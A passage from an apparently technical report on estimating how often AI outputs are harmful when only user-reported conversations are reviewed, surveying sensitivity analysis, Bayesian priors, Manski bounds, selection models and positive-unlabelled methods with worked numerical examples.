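Statisticians usually vary an odds ratio rather than γ. The odds of a report are the chance of a report divided by the chance of no report, and the odds ratio is those odds for harmful outputs divided by those for harmless ones. Dividing the odds of harm among reported outputs by this ratio gives the odds of harm among unreported ones. An odds ratio of 10 implies that about 1.1% of the unreported conversations are harmful. Adding the confirmed cases gives an overall rate of 1.14%, close to the 1.10% for a γ of 10. The results differ more at 100, where the rate is 0.16% for the odds ratio and 0.11% for γ, because e1 is now large. An analyst who borrows a range from another study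 should check which ratio that study used.

Sun and colleagues describe a common version in which the outcome changes the log odds of being observed by the same amount, whatever the recorded features. This assumption is convenient but fits poorly for a service where some harms shock users and others please them. A different range for each type of harm would be easier to defend.

### Putting a prior on the reporting ratio

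A Bayesian analyst also says how likely each value of γ is. This judgment, called a prior, combines with the data to give a probability distribution for the harm rate, called the posterior. When a quantity is identifiable, enough data will usually outweigh any reasonable prior. Here the data determine only r1 and r0, so even with a very large sample, how plausible each compatible harm rate is depends on the prior.

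Suppose one analyst's prior for γ is centred on 4, with 95% probability between 2 and 8, and a colleague's is centred on 40, with 95% probability between 20 and 80. Suppose also that learning r1 and r0 would not change either analyst's beliefs about γ. The first analyst concludes that the harm rate is probably between 1.4% and 5.3%, and the second that it is probably between 0.14% and 0.55%. These ranges don't overlap, and observing another billion conversations with the same reporting shares would not bring them closer together.

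Choosing a prior that looks neutral doesn't settle the harm rate. Suppose an analyst treats every value of π, e1 and e0 from 0% to 100% as equally likely, independently of the others. For given r1 and r0, this prior weights each compatible harm rate in proportion to 1/(π(1 − π)). With unlimited data, the median estimate in the running example is 25%. If the analyst instead treats every harm rate from 0.05% to 99.55% as equally likely once r1 and r0 are known, the median is 49.8%. Both medians depend heavily on the choice of prior, so neither is much evidence about the service.

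Hahn, Murray and Manolopoulou (2014), in *Flexible Prior Specification for Partially Identified Nonlinear Regression with Binary Responses*, faced this problem when estimating how many US companies engage in accounting misconduct. Of their 25,889 yearly company records, about 0.5% showed that regulators had cited the company for misconduct. Their definition rules out false citations, so the rate of misconduct is the cited share divided by the chance of being caught. They set the average chance at 30% and let it vary between companies, for example by making misconduct easier to discover at companies with more press coverage. In all eight versions of the model, the estimated rate of misconduct was at most 15%. They found that the result depended mainly on two assumptions, the average chance of being caught and a ceiling on how likely any one company was to have engaged in misconduct.

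Whether a prior helps depends on how good it is. Gustafson (2011), in *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models*, compared posteriors with simpler alternatives, such as treating every value within the bounds as equally likely. The posteriors performed substantially better in his two examples. But he averaged performance over cases drawn from the same prior used to build the posteriors, so the result applies to analysts whose priors match the world. A safety team with long experience of a particular harm might have such a prior, but a team studying a new product probably wouldn't.

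Readers should at least be able to see what the prior contributed. Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, recommend publishing the estimated bounds and information about the prior alongside any Bayesian interval. They show that in large samples such an interval can leave out values that the data allow. Another option is to use many priors at once. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) does this for economic policy, replacing the part of the prior that data cannot revise with every prior that its assumptions permit. For AI reports, this approach again gives the range from 0.05% to 99.55% if γ is unrestricted. If γ is between 2 and 20, it gives 0.55% to 5.3%, the same as the sensitivity analysis.

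### Where a range for γ could come from

One source is expert judgement. *Semi-Parametric Methods of Handling Missing Data in Mortal Cohorts under Non-Ignorable Missingness* discusses asking experts how strongly missingness depends on the missing value, and cites earlier arguments that experts can answer more meaningfully when the question involves only a few numbers. A provider could ask its moderators how many of 100 users would report a given harmful reply. However, moderators mostly see reported outputs, so they have little experience of users who don't report. Researchers who watch people use the product would be better able to answer.

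Another approach compares harm's effect on reporting with the effect of something the provider can measure. In *Handling Nonmonotone Missing Data with Available Complete-Case Missing Value Assumption* (2022), an observed variable has an estimated coefficient of 2 in a model of the log odds that a value is observed. Giving the unobserved variable a coefficient of 1 therefore assumes that it matters half as much. Similarly, if phone users report ten times as often as website users, an analyst could ask whether harm matters more or less than the choice of platform. The comparison makes the assumed size of harm's effect easier to understand, but provides little evidence that it is correct. Report buttons exist because of harm, so harm could easily have a much larger effect than any recorded feature.

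Outside knowledge of the overall rate can also narrow the range, as *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (2023) proposes for medical risk models. If other evidence put the harm rate π between 0.5% and 2%, the odds formula would put γ between about 5 and 22. γ is unnecessary where π is already known, but a γ estimated for one month or product may help with another, provided reporting habits and the mix of harms are similar. Reviewers could estimate γ in the same way by auditing a random sample of all outputs.

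An upper limit on e1 may be the easiest to justify. The share of all outputs that are confirmed cases is r1 = π × e1, so if users report at most 5% of harmful conversations, the harm rate must be at least 0.05% divided by 5%, or 1%. The table's γ of 100 looks doubtful because it requires users to report 45% of all harmful conversations. The share of users who have ever filed a report is not a safe upper limit on e1, because many of the others may never have met a harmful output. A better way to estimate e1 would be to tell volunteers to expect flawed replies, plant some with obvious but harmless flaws, and count the reports, though volunteers who expect flaws would probably report more than ordinary users do.

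### Manski bounds for AI incident databases

Public databases of AI incidents are harder to use than a provider's own reports. They list harmful events but seldom harmless ones, so they provide no r0 for the odds formula. There is also no natural minimum for e1. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. Nobody has the resources to bring a claim, no journalist covers it, and the operator replaces the system before anyone identifies the pattern.

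Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose using Manski bounds on these databases to study whether failures cause harm more often in highly automated systems. The bounds would show how much of an apparent difference selective reporting could explain, and would widen as the unreported fraction grew. They leave the analysis of actual incidents to future work.

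Such bounds widen quickly as the share of unrecorded incidents grows. Suppose 40% of recorded incidents involve highly automated systems, and half of all incidents go unrecorded. The share among all incidents could then be anywhere from 20%, if none of the unrecorded ones involve such systems, to 70%, if all of them do. If 99% go unrecorded, the range is 0.4% to 99.4%. For chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues' estimates imply an unrecorded share well above 99%.

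The same difficulty affects studies that use incident records for other purposes. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched AI incidents to the risks that companies disclosed in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It warns that the share of incidents without a matching disclosure may differ for companies that receive less coverage. Bounding the share for those companies would require an estimate of how many of their incidents went unrecorded.

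### Are wide bounds useless?

A provider deciding whether to pay for a new safety filter may find a harm rate of "between 0.05% and 10%" too wide to be useful. Manski and Molinari faced the same complaint about their bounds, which put the share of Italians infected by 6 April 2020 between 0.3% and 51%. They reply that, with the data available, only stronger assumptions could narrow the range, and that they saw no credible basis for any. Readers who can defend a stronger assumption can add it. A single figure would look more useful, but its precision would come from the assumptions used to produce it.

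Wide bounds can also settle some disputes. In early 2020, people speculated that COVID-19 was no deadlier than flu, which could have been true if very many infections had gone undetected. Stoye's upper limit on infections in Italy implied that at least 0.26% of those infected by 24 April had died, which is too high for flu. He assumed only a range for the accuracy of the tests and that infected people were no less likely than others to be tested. In the running example, a provider that claimed a harm rate below 0.01% would be wrong whatever the value of γ, because the confirmed cases alone make up 0.05% of conversations.

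When the bounds do not settle a decision, the odds formula shows what the decision depends on. Suppose the provider will pay for the filter if more than 1% of conversations are harmful. A harm rate of 1% corresponds to a γ of 11 and an e1 of 5%, so the provider should buy the filter if users report fewer than one in 20 harmful conversations. People who know the product may be able to judge with some confidence whether users report that few, even if they could not name a value for γ. If they can't, the provider needs to check some of the conversations that nobody reported.

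## Results that use a severity score instead of a yes-or-no label

Instead of a yes-or-no verdict, reviewers who check a report can give the output a severity score S and count it as harmful when S is above some cutoff. A provider with 50,000 reports would then have a histogram of 50,000 scores, rather than just the two shares r1 and r0 that yes-or-no verdicts give. Miao and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the distribution of S across all outputs, including unreported ones, can be recovered from the shape of this histogram. The harm rate is the share of that distribution above the cutoff. Their theorems don't require an exclusion restriction, but they do require strong assumptions about shape.

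### What the analyst has to assume

At each score, the reports reveal a product: the share of outputs with that score, multiplied by the chance that users report such an output. To recover the harm rate, the analyst has to split the product into its two factors. Miao and colleagues do this by assuming a form for each. In the simplest case, severity follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with unknown mean μ and variance σ², and the chance of a report is

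P(R = 1 | S) = F(α + βS)

Here F is a known curve that climbs from 0 to 1. The number α sets the general level of reporting, and β sets how strongly severity affects it. Users report severe outputs more readily than mild ones if β is positive, and less readily if it is negative. Two common choices for F are the logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and the probit curve, Φ(z), which is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of z. With suitable scaling, the two curves look almost the same except where they are close to 0 or 1.

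Neither assumption is enough on its own. *Identification, Doubly Robust Estimation, and Semiparametric Efficiency Theory of Nonignorable Missing Data* points out that if severity is normally distributed but the chance of a report can vary with severity in any way, the data do not determine the distribution of severity.

Miao and colleagues give a counterexample for the reverse case, where reporting follows a probit curve but severity can have any distribution. Scores might be spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, with a reporting chance of Φ(S). Or they might be more concentrated towards the upper end of that range, with density 2Φ(S), while users report 50% of outputs whatever their score. Both versions produce the same distribution of reported scores. If harm means a score above 0, the harm rate is 50% in the first version and 60% in the second.

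*A Review of Statistical Methods for Handling Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) notes that even models that assume a form for both curves are identifiable only under further conditions.

### Normal severity and the tail of the reporting curve

The further conditions for normal severity are in Miao and colleagues' Theorem 1. Unlimited reports always determine σ² and the size of β, but not always its sign. They determine everything, including the harm rate, if the analyst knows the sign of β or if F satisfies a requirement called Condition A:

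For every δ > 0, F(z)/e^(δz) tends to 0 or to infinity as z → −∞.

The chance of a report must not fall exponentially as α + βS becomes very low. The probit curve meets this condition because it falls much faster, roughly like e^(−z²/2), so the ratio tends to 0. The robit curve, which is built from the heavier-tailed t distribution, meets it because it falls more slowly, so the ratio tends to infinity. The logistic curve fails because it is almost exactly e^z when z is very low, so the ratio for δ = 1 tends to 1.

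Exponential tails cause trouble because multiplying a bell curve by an exponential gives another bell curve of the same width, shifted sideways. The logistic curve also satisfies F(z) = e^z × F(−z), so an analyst can swap a reporting curve that rises with severity for one that falls, and absorb the leftover factor e^z by shifting the distribution of severity.

This is how the tie described earlier, between an average of 1 and an average of 2, arises in Miao and colleagues' Example 3. Applying that example to an AI service where harm means a severity above 2 gives the following two models.

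| | Reporting rises with severity | Reporting falls with severity |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity | 1 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1 |
| Log odds of a report | S − 1.5 | 1.5 − S |
| Share of outputs with a report | 40% | 40% |
| Harm rate π | 16% | 50% |

The two models predict the same number of reports at every score. At a severity of 2, for example, the bell curve in the first column has height 0.242 and users report 62.2% of those outputs, so the product is 0.151. In the second column, the height is 0.399 and users report 37.8%, so the product is also 0.151.

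An analyst who knows the sign of β can determine the harm rate. If β is positive, the model implies that users report nearly all sufficiently severe outputs. The far upper end of the histogram then follows the true bell curve, so the analyst can use it to locate the curve's centre. If β is negative, the analyst can use the far lower end instead. An analyst who knows that β is positive can reject the second column and conclude that the harm rate is 16%.

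Exact ties of this kind are rare even with logistic reporting. They require the log odds of a report at average severity to equal −β²σ²/2, which is −0.5 in both columns. Miao and colleagues show that, in a linear model with recorded features, the analyst can use the reports to test for a tie, and that at most two sets of values can fit. Most identifying assumptions cannot be tested this way, but the test relies on the bell curve and the logistic curve being correct.

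### When the sign of β is knowable

For violent images that nobody requested, users probably report the worst ones most readily. For sexualised images made on request, β may well be negative, because a worse image makes a report more incriminating for the user who requested it. For wrong medical advice, the sign of β is hard to guess. A tenfold dosing error is more dangerous than a twofold one and perhaps easier to spot, but a patient who suffers the worst outcome may be unable to report anything.

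Severity must also affect reporting in the same direction over the whole range of scores, because F is always increasing. Suppose users of a chatbot report insults more often than mild rudeness, but the most severe outputs on the same scale are weapon instructions that users asked for and so rarely report. Reporting then rises with severity and later falls, and no value of β can describe that pattern. Scoring each type of harm separately would help, as it did for the assumption that γ is at least 1.

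That assumption gave only an upper limit of 10% on the harm rate in the running example. Here, knowing the sign of β is similar knowledge, but it gives an exact figure. The extra precision comes entirely from the assumed curves.

### Severity with several clusters or heavy tails

A single bell curve poorly describes a service where most outputs are harmless and a small cluster is much worse. Theorem 4 therefore allows severity to follow a normal mixture, which is a blend of bell curves. The number of curves and their centres, widths and sizes can all be unknown. The reports still determine all of these, along with α and β, if F satisfies Condition A and a further Condition B.

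Condition B concerns the upper end of the reporting curve, where F(z) approaches 1 as z grows. A shifted or stretched copy, F(θ0 + θ1z) with θ1 positive, also approaches 1, so the gap between them shrinks. Condition B requires that the gap not shrink at the rate e^(−δ1z² − δ2z) for any nonnegative δ1 and δ2 that are not both zero. Normal and exponential curves fall toward zero at these rates. If the gap shrank at such a rate, a small change in the reporting curve could be mistaken for a small change in the mixture. Logistic reporting fails this condition too. Probit reporting narrowly passes because its gap shrinks like a normal curve divided by z, and it would fail without the division by z.

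Theorem 5 covers severity scores with heavy tails, where extreme scores are more common than under a bell curve. It assumes a mixture of t distributions with different centres but the same width and tail heaviness. F must satisfy Condition C, which requires that for any θ0, any positive θ1 and any positive M, at most one of these two limits is finite and positive.

- z^M × [F(θ0 + θ1z) − F(z)] as z → +∞
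- z^M × [1 − F(θ0 + θ1z)/F(z)] as z → −∞

Roughly, changes to the reporting curve must not look like power laws at both ends. Logistic, probit and robit reporting all meet this condition. Logistic reporting meets it here because the tail of a t distribution is a power law, and multiplying a power law by an exponential does not give another power law. The tie between 16% and 50% therefore depends on how rare the most extreme outputs are, which few providers could claim to know.

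The choice of distribution matters even when few values are missing. Miao and colleagues reanalysed data on 3,328 people's spending on outpatient care, with 526 values missing. Using a single normal distribution, they found no significant evidence that spending affected whether it was recorded. They did find such evidence using a t distribution or a mixture of two normal distributions. If the assumed distribution can change the conclusion with 16% of values missing, it is likely to matter much more with 99.5% missing.

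### When reporting depends on a hidden group

The mixture theorems assume that the chance of a report depends only on the score S, so two outputs with the same score are equally likely to be reported, even if one belongs to a harmless cluster and the other to a harmful one. The theorems do not hold if users react to something about harmful outputs that the score leaves out.

In Miao and colleagues' Example 7, outputs belong to two hidden groups, whose scores both average 0 but have standard deviations of 1 and 2. The reporting rate can differ between the groups, but within a group it doesn't depend on the score. Suppose reported outputs from the first group make up 25% of all outputs, and reported outputs from the second make up another 25%. The first group could then be anywhere from just over 25% of all outputs, with users reporting nearly all of it, to just under 75%, with users reporting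 about a third of it. The histogram of reported scores is the same across this range, so the group's size can't be determined from it.

The same problem arises when the two hidden groups are the harmful and harmless outputs. The two quarters are then r1 and r0, and the harm rate has the same assumption-free bounds as before. A score that separated the groups perfectly would save reviewers from labelling reports, but it would not reveal how many harmful outputs went unreported.

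Theorem 6 restores identifiability by restricting how groups can differ. If group k has mean μk and standard deviation σk, the chance of a report must have the form

F( [α × a(σk) + β × (S − b(μk))] / c(σk) )

The analyst must know the functions a, b and c in advance, α and β must be the same for every group, and F must satisfy Conditions A and B. The idea comes from wage surveys, where people might decide whether to answer by comparing their pay with their city's average. In one version, the chance of observing a score depends only on how many standard deviations it is from its group's mean. Miao and colleagues note that the same proportion is then missing from every group. For harmful and harmless outputs, this amounts to assuming that γ is 1, which an analyst of user reports cannot do.

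Other versions allow γ to differ from 1, but only through the groups' means and spreads. None has a separate number for how users treat harmful outputs as such. A requested image and an unrequested one could have the same severity score but very different chances of being reported, which the theorem does not allow.

Research on clustering offers a partial solution. *Model-based Clustering with Missing Not At Random Data* (Sportisse, Marbac and colleagues, 2021) allows the chance that a value is missing to depend on the value itself, on the hidden group, or on both. Each case has several variables, which can go missing separately. The motivating data come from a French registry of 8,248 patients with major injuries, where doctors in an emergency may treat a patient before measuring the heart rate. Only 1.4% of patients had complete records, but 11% of the values were missing overall, so nearly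 every patient had plenty of recorded information.

With several variables, an analyst can estimate how often each group's values go missing. Suppose a hospital measures heart rate and blood pressure, and the two go missing independently within each group. Among patients with a recorded blood pressure, the analyst can see how often the heart rate is missing and for what kind of patient. This doesn't work for user reports, because a reviewer sees the whole output if someone reports it and none of it otherwise.

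For yes-or-no and other categorical variables, Sportisse and colleagues find that the parameters are identifiable only when missingness depends on the hidden group alone. The model is not identifiable when missingness depends on the value, as it does when harm itself affects reporting. They generally recommend the simpler group-only version. In simulations with half the values missing, it identified the correct number of groups in 98% of runs with 500 cases and 20% of runs with 100 cases.

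### Effects of features without the overall level

Reports can determine some quantities even when they can't determine the harm rate. Theorem 3 of Miao and colleagues assumes that severity is normally distributed, with a constant variance and a mean that depends on a recorded feature x. Under this assumption, the reports always determine how the mean changes with x, even if they don't determine its level.

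Their example uses logistic reporting and has two models that fit the same data. The mean rises by 0.5 for each unit of x in both models, but at x = 0 it is 0 in one and 2 in the other. Suppose x is the length of a conversation and harm again means a severity above 2. Moving from x = 0 to x = 1 then raises the harm rate from 2.3% to 6.7% in the first model and from 50% to 69% in the second. The provider learns how much mean severity rises with conversation length, but not what the harm rate is or how much it changes.

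Economists have studied a version of this problem since the 1970s, because surveys record wages only for people who work. The standard solution, James Heckman's selection model, assumes that wages and the decision to work both depend linearly on recorded features, and that their unexplained parts follow a joint normal distribution. Miao and colleagues point out that these assumptions are equivalent to normal severity with probit reporting. If a person with given features works with probability Φ(z), the average wage among workers with those features equals the true average plus a constant times φ(z)/Φ(z), where φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z.

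The model can recover the level of wages as well as the effects of features. But when the same features affect both wages and employment, only the curvature of φ(z)/Φ(z) distinguishes the correction from the features' ordinary effects. Pan and Zhang (2024), in *Locally robust semiparametric estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions*, warn that this function is nearly straight when z varies little, so it then provides little information. Rare reporting makes this worse, because the function stays within about 0.1% of a straight line for reporting rates between 0.1% and 1%. A provider whose phone users report 1% of outputs and whose website users report 0.1% would have almost no curvature to use.

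Without the assumption of joint normality, even the effects of features become uncertain. According to Pan and Zhang, Gary Chamberlain showed in 1986 that these effects are not identifiable in the linear model unless some feature affects employment but not wages. *Selection Without Exclusion* (Honoré and Hu, 2020) shows that without such a feature, knowing any one effect determines all the others, so the possible combinations lie on a line segment.

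Their method is easiest to see with two groups of people. For each group, the analyst draws the curve of observed wages, scaled so that the area under it equals the share of the group in work. In their model, the group more likely to work has at least as many observed people at every level of the unexplained part of wages. So when the analyst shifts the other group's curve by the true wage gap, it must fit under the first group's curve, and the analyst can rule out any gap for which it doesn't.

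The range can be narrow. Using US survey data from 2003 to 2016, Honoré and Hu estimated that log wages were between 0.080 and 0.086 lower for third-generation Mexican-American women than for non-Hispanic white women with the same characteristics. The 95% confidence interval was wider, from 0.046 to 0.107. They also prove that one end of the range equals the true value if the unexplained part of wages has thin enough tails and its effect on employment always runs in the same direction. Miao and colleagues' result also depends on tail behaviour and requires the analyst to know a direction. Between 61% and 71% of people in each group were working, far above any provider's reporting rate.

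Later work narrows the range to a single value by letting employment depend nonlinearly on features. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Point-identifying semiparametric sample selection models with no excluded variable*, assume that the bias from selection depends only on the probability of being observed. Suppose users report 0.5% of 5-message conversations and 0.5% of 40-message conversations. Selective reporting then distorts average severity equally at both lengths, so any difference between the two averages reflects conversation length alone. Pan and Zhang reach a similar result independently. Kim and Lee's estimates of wage gaps often fall outside Honoré and Hu's bounds, which suggests that the assumption of linear selection matters.

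None of this gives a harm rate, which requires the level of severity as well as the effects of features. Kim and Lee set the intercept of their wage equation to zero because they cannot separate it from selection bias. Pan and Zhang describe an established way to recover the intercept, called identification at infinity. It uses people who are almost certain to be observed and therefore have almost no selection bias. For AI reports, this would require a group of conversations that users nearly always report. Such a group is hard to think of, but a provider could create something similar by reviewing every conversation of a certain kind.

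### Modelling the scores of reported outputs

The methods of Miao and colleagues start with an assumption about the severity of all outputs, most of which nobody has scored. *Identification enhanced generalised linear model estimation with nonignorable missing outcomes* (Beppu, Choi and colleagues, 2022) starts with the reported outputs instead. The analyst can check this part of the model by fitting several distributions to the reported scores and keeping the one that fits best.

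The distribution of unreported scores follows from a second assumption, that the log odds of reporting are h(x) + βS, where h(x) is the direct effect of recorded features. If reported scores with features x are normal with mean m(x) and variance σ², then unreported scores with those features are normal with the same variance and mean m(x) − βσ². For example, suppose reported scores have mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and outputs scoring above 4.28 are harmful. Then 10% of reported outputs are harmful. The share among unreported outputs is 10% if β is 0 and 3.7% if β is 0.5.

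The result therefore depends on β, which the analyst infers from how reporting rates vary with x. In this model, the log odds of a report at x are h(x) + βm(x) − β²σ²/2. Suppose x is conversation length, m(x) contains a term 0.6x², and the observed log odds contain a term 0.3x². If h(x) has no x² term, all the curvature in reporting must come from severity, so β = 0.3/0.6 = 0.5.

Beppu and colleagues describe their conditions as testable with the observed data. An analyst can test whether the severity of reported outputs curves with length, but cannot use the data to rule out a curved effect of length itself on reporting. If users tire of long conversations and leave without reporting anything, h(x) could contain the whole 0.3x² term and β would be 0. The method replaces the usual exclusion restriction on a variable with one on a single term in an equation, which may be harder to defend because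 few people have firm beliefs about squared terms.

The method did well in a test where the answer was known. Beppu and colleagues took a survey of 17,632 Korean households and hid the incomes of those headed by women, leaving 74% visible. The true average log income was 8.316. Their method estimated 8.324, while the visible households alone averaged 8.513 and a method that assumed incomes were missing at random estimated 8.379. In simulations, however, accuracy fell quickly as the curvature weakened. The true β was 0.24, and the typical error in estimating it rose from 0.15 with strong curvature to 0.26 with moderate curvature and 1.16 with none.

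### What happens when 99.5% of scores are missing

Severity scores for AI outputs would be missing far more often than the data in these studies. Between about 15% and 50% of outcomes are missing in Miao and colleagues' simulations, between 10% and 50% in those of Sportisse and colleagues, and between 29% and 39% in Honoré and Hu's wage data. In the running example, 99.5% are missing. The percentage missing affects the precision of an estimate but not identifiability.

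Suppose the 50,000 reported scores form a bell curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and an output counts as harmful if it scores above 4.28, so reviewers confirm 10% of the reports. Assume also that severity is exactly normal and reporting exactly probit, so Theorem 1 applies. The table shows three models in which users report 0.5% of outputs.

| | Severity raises reporting | Severity has no effect | Severity lowers reporting |
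|---|---|---|---|
| β | 0.51 | 0 | −0.51 |
| α | −3.66 | −2.58 | −0.62 |
| Mean severity of all outputs | 1.35 | 3 | 4.65 |
| Standard deviation of all outputs | 1.14 | 1 | 1.14 |
| Mean of reported scores | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Standard deviation of reported scores | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skewness of reported scores | 0.008 | 0 | −0.008 |
| Harm rate π | 0.5% | 10% | 63% |

Almost the only visible difference is a tiny skewness, or lopsidedness, in the histogram. With 50,000 reports, the standard error of skewness is 0.011, which is larger than the difference between neighbouring columns. Skewness would be three standard errors from zero only if the harm rate were about 0.15% or about 86%. So even if every assumption holds exactly, the scores narrow the assumption-free range of 0.05% to 99.55% only to roughly 0.15% to 86%.

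More reports would narrow the range further, but severity would then have to follow a bell curve more closely than any severity scale could guarantee. Suppose severity has no effect on reporting and the true harm rate is 10%, but severity has a natural skewness of 0.034, far too little to notice on a graph. An analyst who assumed a perfect bell curve would attribute the skewness to selective reporting and estimate the harm rate at about 0.15%.

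Miao and colleagues' simulations are more encouraging partly because the outcome strongly affects whether it is observed. In one of their probit settings, the chance of observing the outcome is 84% at the mean and 16% one standard deviation below it. In the simulations, using the wrong reporting curve does little harm to the estimated mean when 30% to 40% of values are missing, but nothing suggests that this would hold for user reports.

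Another difficulty is that a severity score, unlike a wage, has no natural units, so its scale depends on whoever designed it. Stretching the upper end of the scale changes both the distribution of S and the shape of the reporting curve, so there is no particular reason to expect severity to be normal and reporting to be probit on the same scale. Many scales also have only a few levels. With a five-point scale, the analyst can calculate only five numbers from the reports, which are the shares of all outputs that were both scored at a given level and reported. But there are six unknowns: α, β and the shares of outputs at four of the levels, since the fifth share follows from the others. The analyst can close the gap by assuming that the five levels are slices of a bell curve, but the answer then depends on that assumption and not on the data alone.

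A yes-or-no label is the extreme case because its two levels leave no tail in which to compare reporting curves. Probit and logistic reporting become interchangeable, since with suitable α and β either curve can produce any e1 and e0 strictly between 0 and 1. If reviewers record only whether an output was harmful, assumed curves can help only through how harm and reporting vary with recorded features.

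## Results that rely on the shape of the harm and reporting curves

With yes-or-no verdicts, the shapes that matter are those of the harm rate π(x) and the reporting probability e1(x) as recorded features x change. Suppose that reports are never false, or that the analyst keeps only the confirmed ones. The share of outputs with features x that become confirmed cases is then a product:

r1(x) = π(x) × e1(x)

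The analyst cannot use reports at a single value of x to separate the factors in this product, as the assumption-free bounds showed, and so has to assume something about how each factor changes with x.

### Partial observability in economics

Dale Poirier studied this kind of product in *Partial observability in bivariate probit models* (1980). Ho explains in *The Cost of Partial Observability in the Bivariate Probit Model* (1982) that Poirier's assumptions about the data came from earlier research on job training. In that research, a trainee stays with a company only if the employer offers a job and the trainee wants it, and the data show only who stayed. When a trainee leaves, the researcher can't tell whether the employer, the trainee or both said no. Similarly, an output without a confirmed report may have been harmless, or it may have been harmful but not reported.

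Poirier's model gives each decision a probit curve and lets the unexplained parts of the two decisions be correlated. Economists usually add an exclusion restriction, which is a variable that enters one equation but not the other. *Difference-in-Differences with a Misclassified Treatment* (2022) states that Poirier's identification conditions require one. Wiggins and Poi, in *Bivariate probit with partial observability and a single dependent variable*, a guide for users of the Stata statistics software, warn that the model is particularly difficult to estimate when both equations contain the same features, and may not be identifiable. Poirier (2014), in *Identification in multivariate partial observability probit*, extends the idea to more than two decisions. This is closer to user reports, where a harmful output has to pass several steps before anyone reports it.

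Ho calculated how much precision researchers lose when they see only the product. The loss was large, and it grew as more observations fell into the ambiguous group, which in the running example contains 99.95% of conversations. Any extra information about the separate decisions reduced the loss markedly, and the first piece helped most.

In one of Ho's intermediate cases, the researcher always sees one party's decision and sees the other's only when the first party says yes. Reviewed reports fit this case exactly, with R as the first decision and Y as the second. *Estimating Program Participation with Partial Validation* (2025) applies a similar structure to surveys in which researchers can check some people's claims to have joined a programme but nobody's denials. Ho's results suggest that a provider should keep its 45,000 dismissed reports in the analysis, although methods for positive-unlabelled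 data don't use them.

### Two logistic curves

Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, show that assumed curves can nearly replace the exclusion restriction. They let both factors follow the logistic curve, L(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With a single feature x, their model is

π(x) = L(a + bx)

e1(x) = L(c + dx)

Their Theorem 1 states that if the product is known at every x, only one pair of logistic curves can have produced it, but the product does not show which curve is harm and which is reporting. The reason is easiest to see by turning the product upside down:

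1/r1(x) = 1 + e^(−a − bx) + e^(−c − dx) + e^(−(a + c) − (b + d)x)

With unlimited data, we know the left side at every x, and we can use how it changes with x to separate the exponential terms on the right. One term gives a and b, and another gives c and d. Swapping the two pairs leaves the sum unchanged. The feature also has to affect at least one of the curves, because otherwise r1 is a single number and any split of it fits the data.

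The table shows a service where x is the number of messages in a conversation.

| Messages | Confirmed cases | Version 1: harm rate | Version 1: e1 | Version 2: harm rate | Version 2: e1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.20% | 1.0% | 20% | 20% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 0.25% | 1.7% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| 30 | 0.30% | 3.0% | 10% | 10% | 3.0% |

For 10-message conversations, the harm rate is 1% in one version and 20% in the other. The versions also differ on whether longer conversations are more or less dangerous.

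Furmańczyk and colleagues choose between the versions by assuming that the absolute values of the intercept and slopes add up to more for the harm curve than for the reporting curve. Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023), in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*, make a similar assumption, and one of their motivating examples is users reporting illegal content on social networks. The assumption is mathematically convenient, but nothing about harm or reporting makes it true. Which version it selects can even depend on how the analyst measures x. In the table, it selects Version 1 if x is the number of messages. If x is the number of messages minus 100, both curves stay the same but their intercepts change, and the assumption selects Version 2.

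Knowledge of the product is a better guide. A provider may be sure that far fewer than 20% of its short conversations are harmful, which rules out Version 2. Such knowledge wouldn't help to choose between a 1% harm rate with 2% reporting and a 2% harm rate with 1% reporting.

Dismissed reports could also show which curve is the harm rate. Their share is r0(x) = (1 − π(x)) × e0(x), and if harm is logistic, the harmless share 1 − π(x) is logistic too, with the signs of a and b reversed. If e0(x) is also logistic, the analyst can split r0(x) into two curves and check whether one mirrors a curve from the confirmed reports, which would then be the harm rate. This method requires assuming the shape of a third curve, and when harm is rare, the harmless share is so close to 100% at every x that its shape is hard to detect.

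The logistic assumption is doubtful when an analyst pools different harms. Even if unrequested violent images and false medical claims each had a logistic harm curve and a logistic reporting curve, the combined curves would not generally be logistic. Rejchel and colleagues acknowledge the specific form of the reporting curve as a limitation of their approach.

### Logistic harm with constant reporting probabilities

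Unreviewed reports include false alarms, so their share is no longer a simple product. Duan, Ning and colleagues (2021), in *On the global identifiability of logistic regression models with misclassified outcomes*, cover this case. Their concern is health records, where a recorded diagnosis can be wrong in either direction. In terms of user reports, they assume that harm is logistic and that e1 and e0 are the same at every x:

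P(R = 1 | x) = e0 + (e1 − e0) × L(a + bx)

This model has a tie of its own, because exchanging e1 with e0 and calling the harmful outputs harmless gives the same reports. Duan and colleagues remove it by requiring what amounts to e1 > e0, or a reporting ratio γ above 1. They also assume that each feature takes at least two values and that every combination of values occurs. Under these conditions, their Theorem 3.1 says that the data determine e1, e0 and the whole harm curve if and only if at least one of the following holds:

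- A feature with at least four values has a nonzero coefficient in the harm curve.
- Two features have nonzero coefficients, and at least one of them takes three or more values.
- Three features have nonzero coefficients.

A single feature needs four values because there are four unknowns (e1, e0, a and b) and each value of x gives one reporting rate. Platform alone would not be enough if its only values were phone and website. Three yes-or-no features, such as phone or website, English or another language, and new or old account, would be enough if each had its own relationship with harm and none affected reporting.

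If no feature is related to harm, the reporting rate is flat and the harm rate is not identifiable. Duan and colleagues show that the usual likelihood ratio test is still valid for testing whether any relationship exists. A provider could therefore learn that harm varies with conversation length before it knows how much harm there is.

Requiring γ to be above 1 is risky for harms that users like. If γ is below 1, the method swaps the two groups, and a harm rate of 10% is estimated as 90%.

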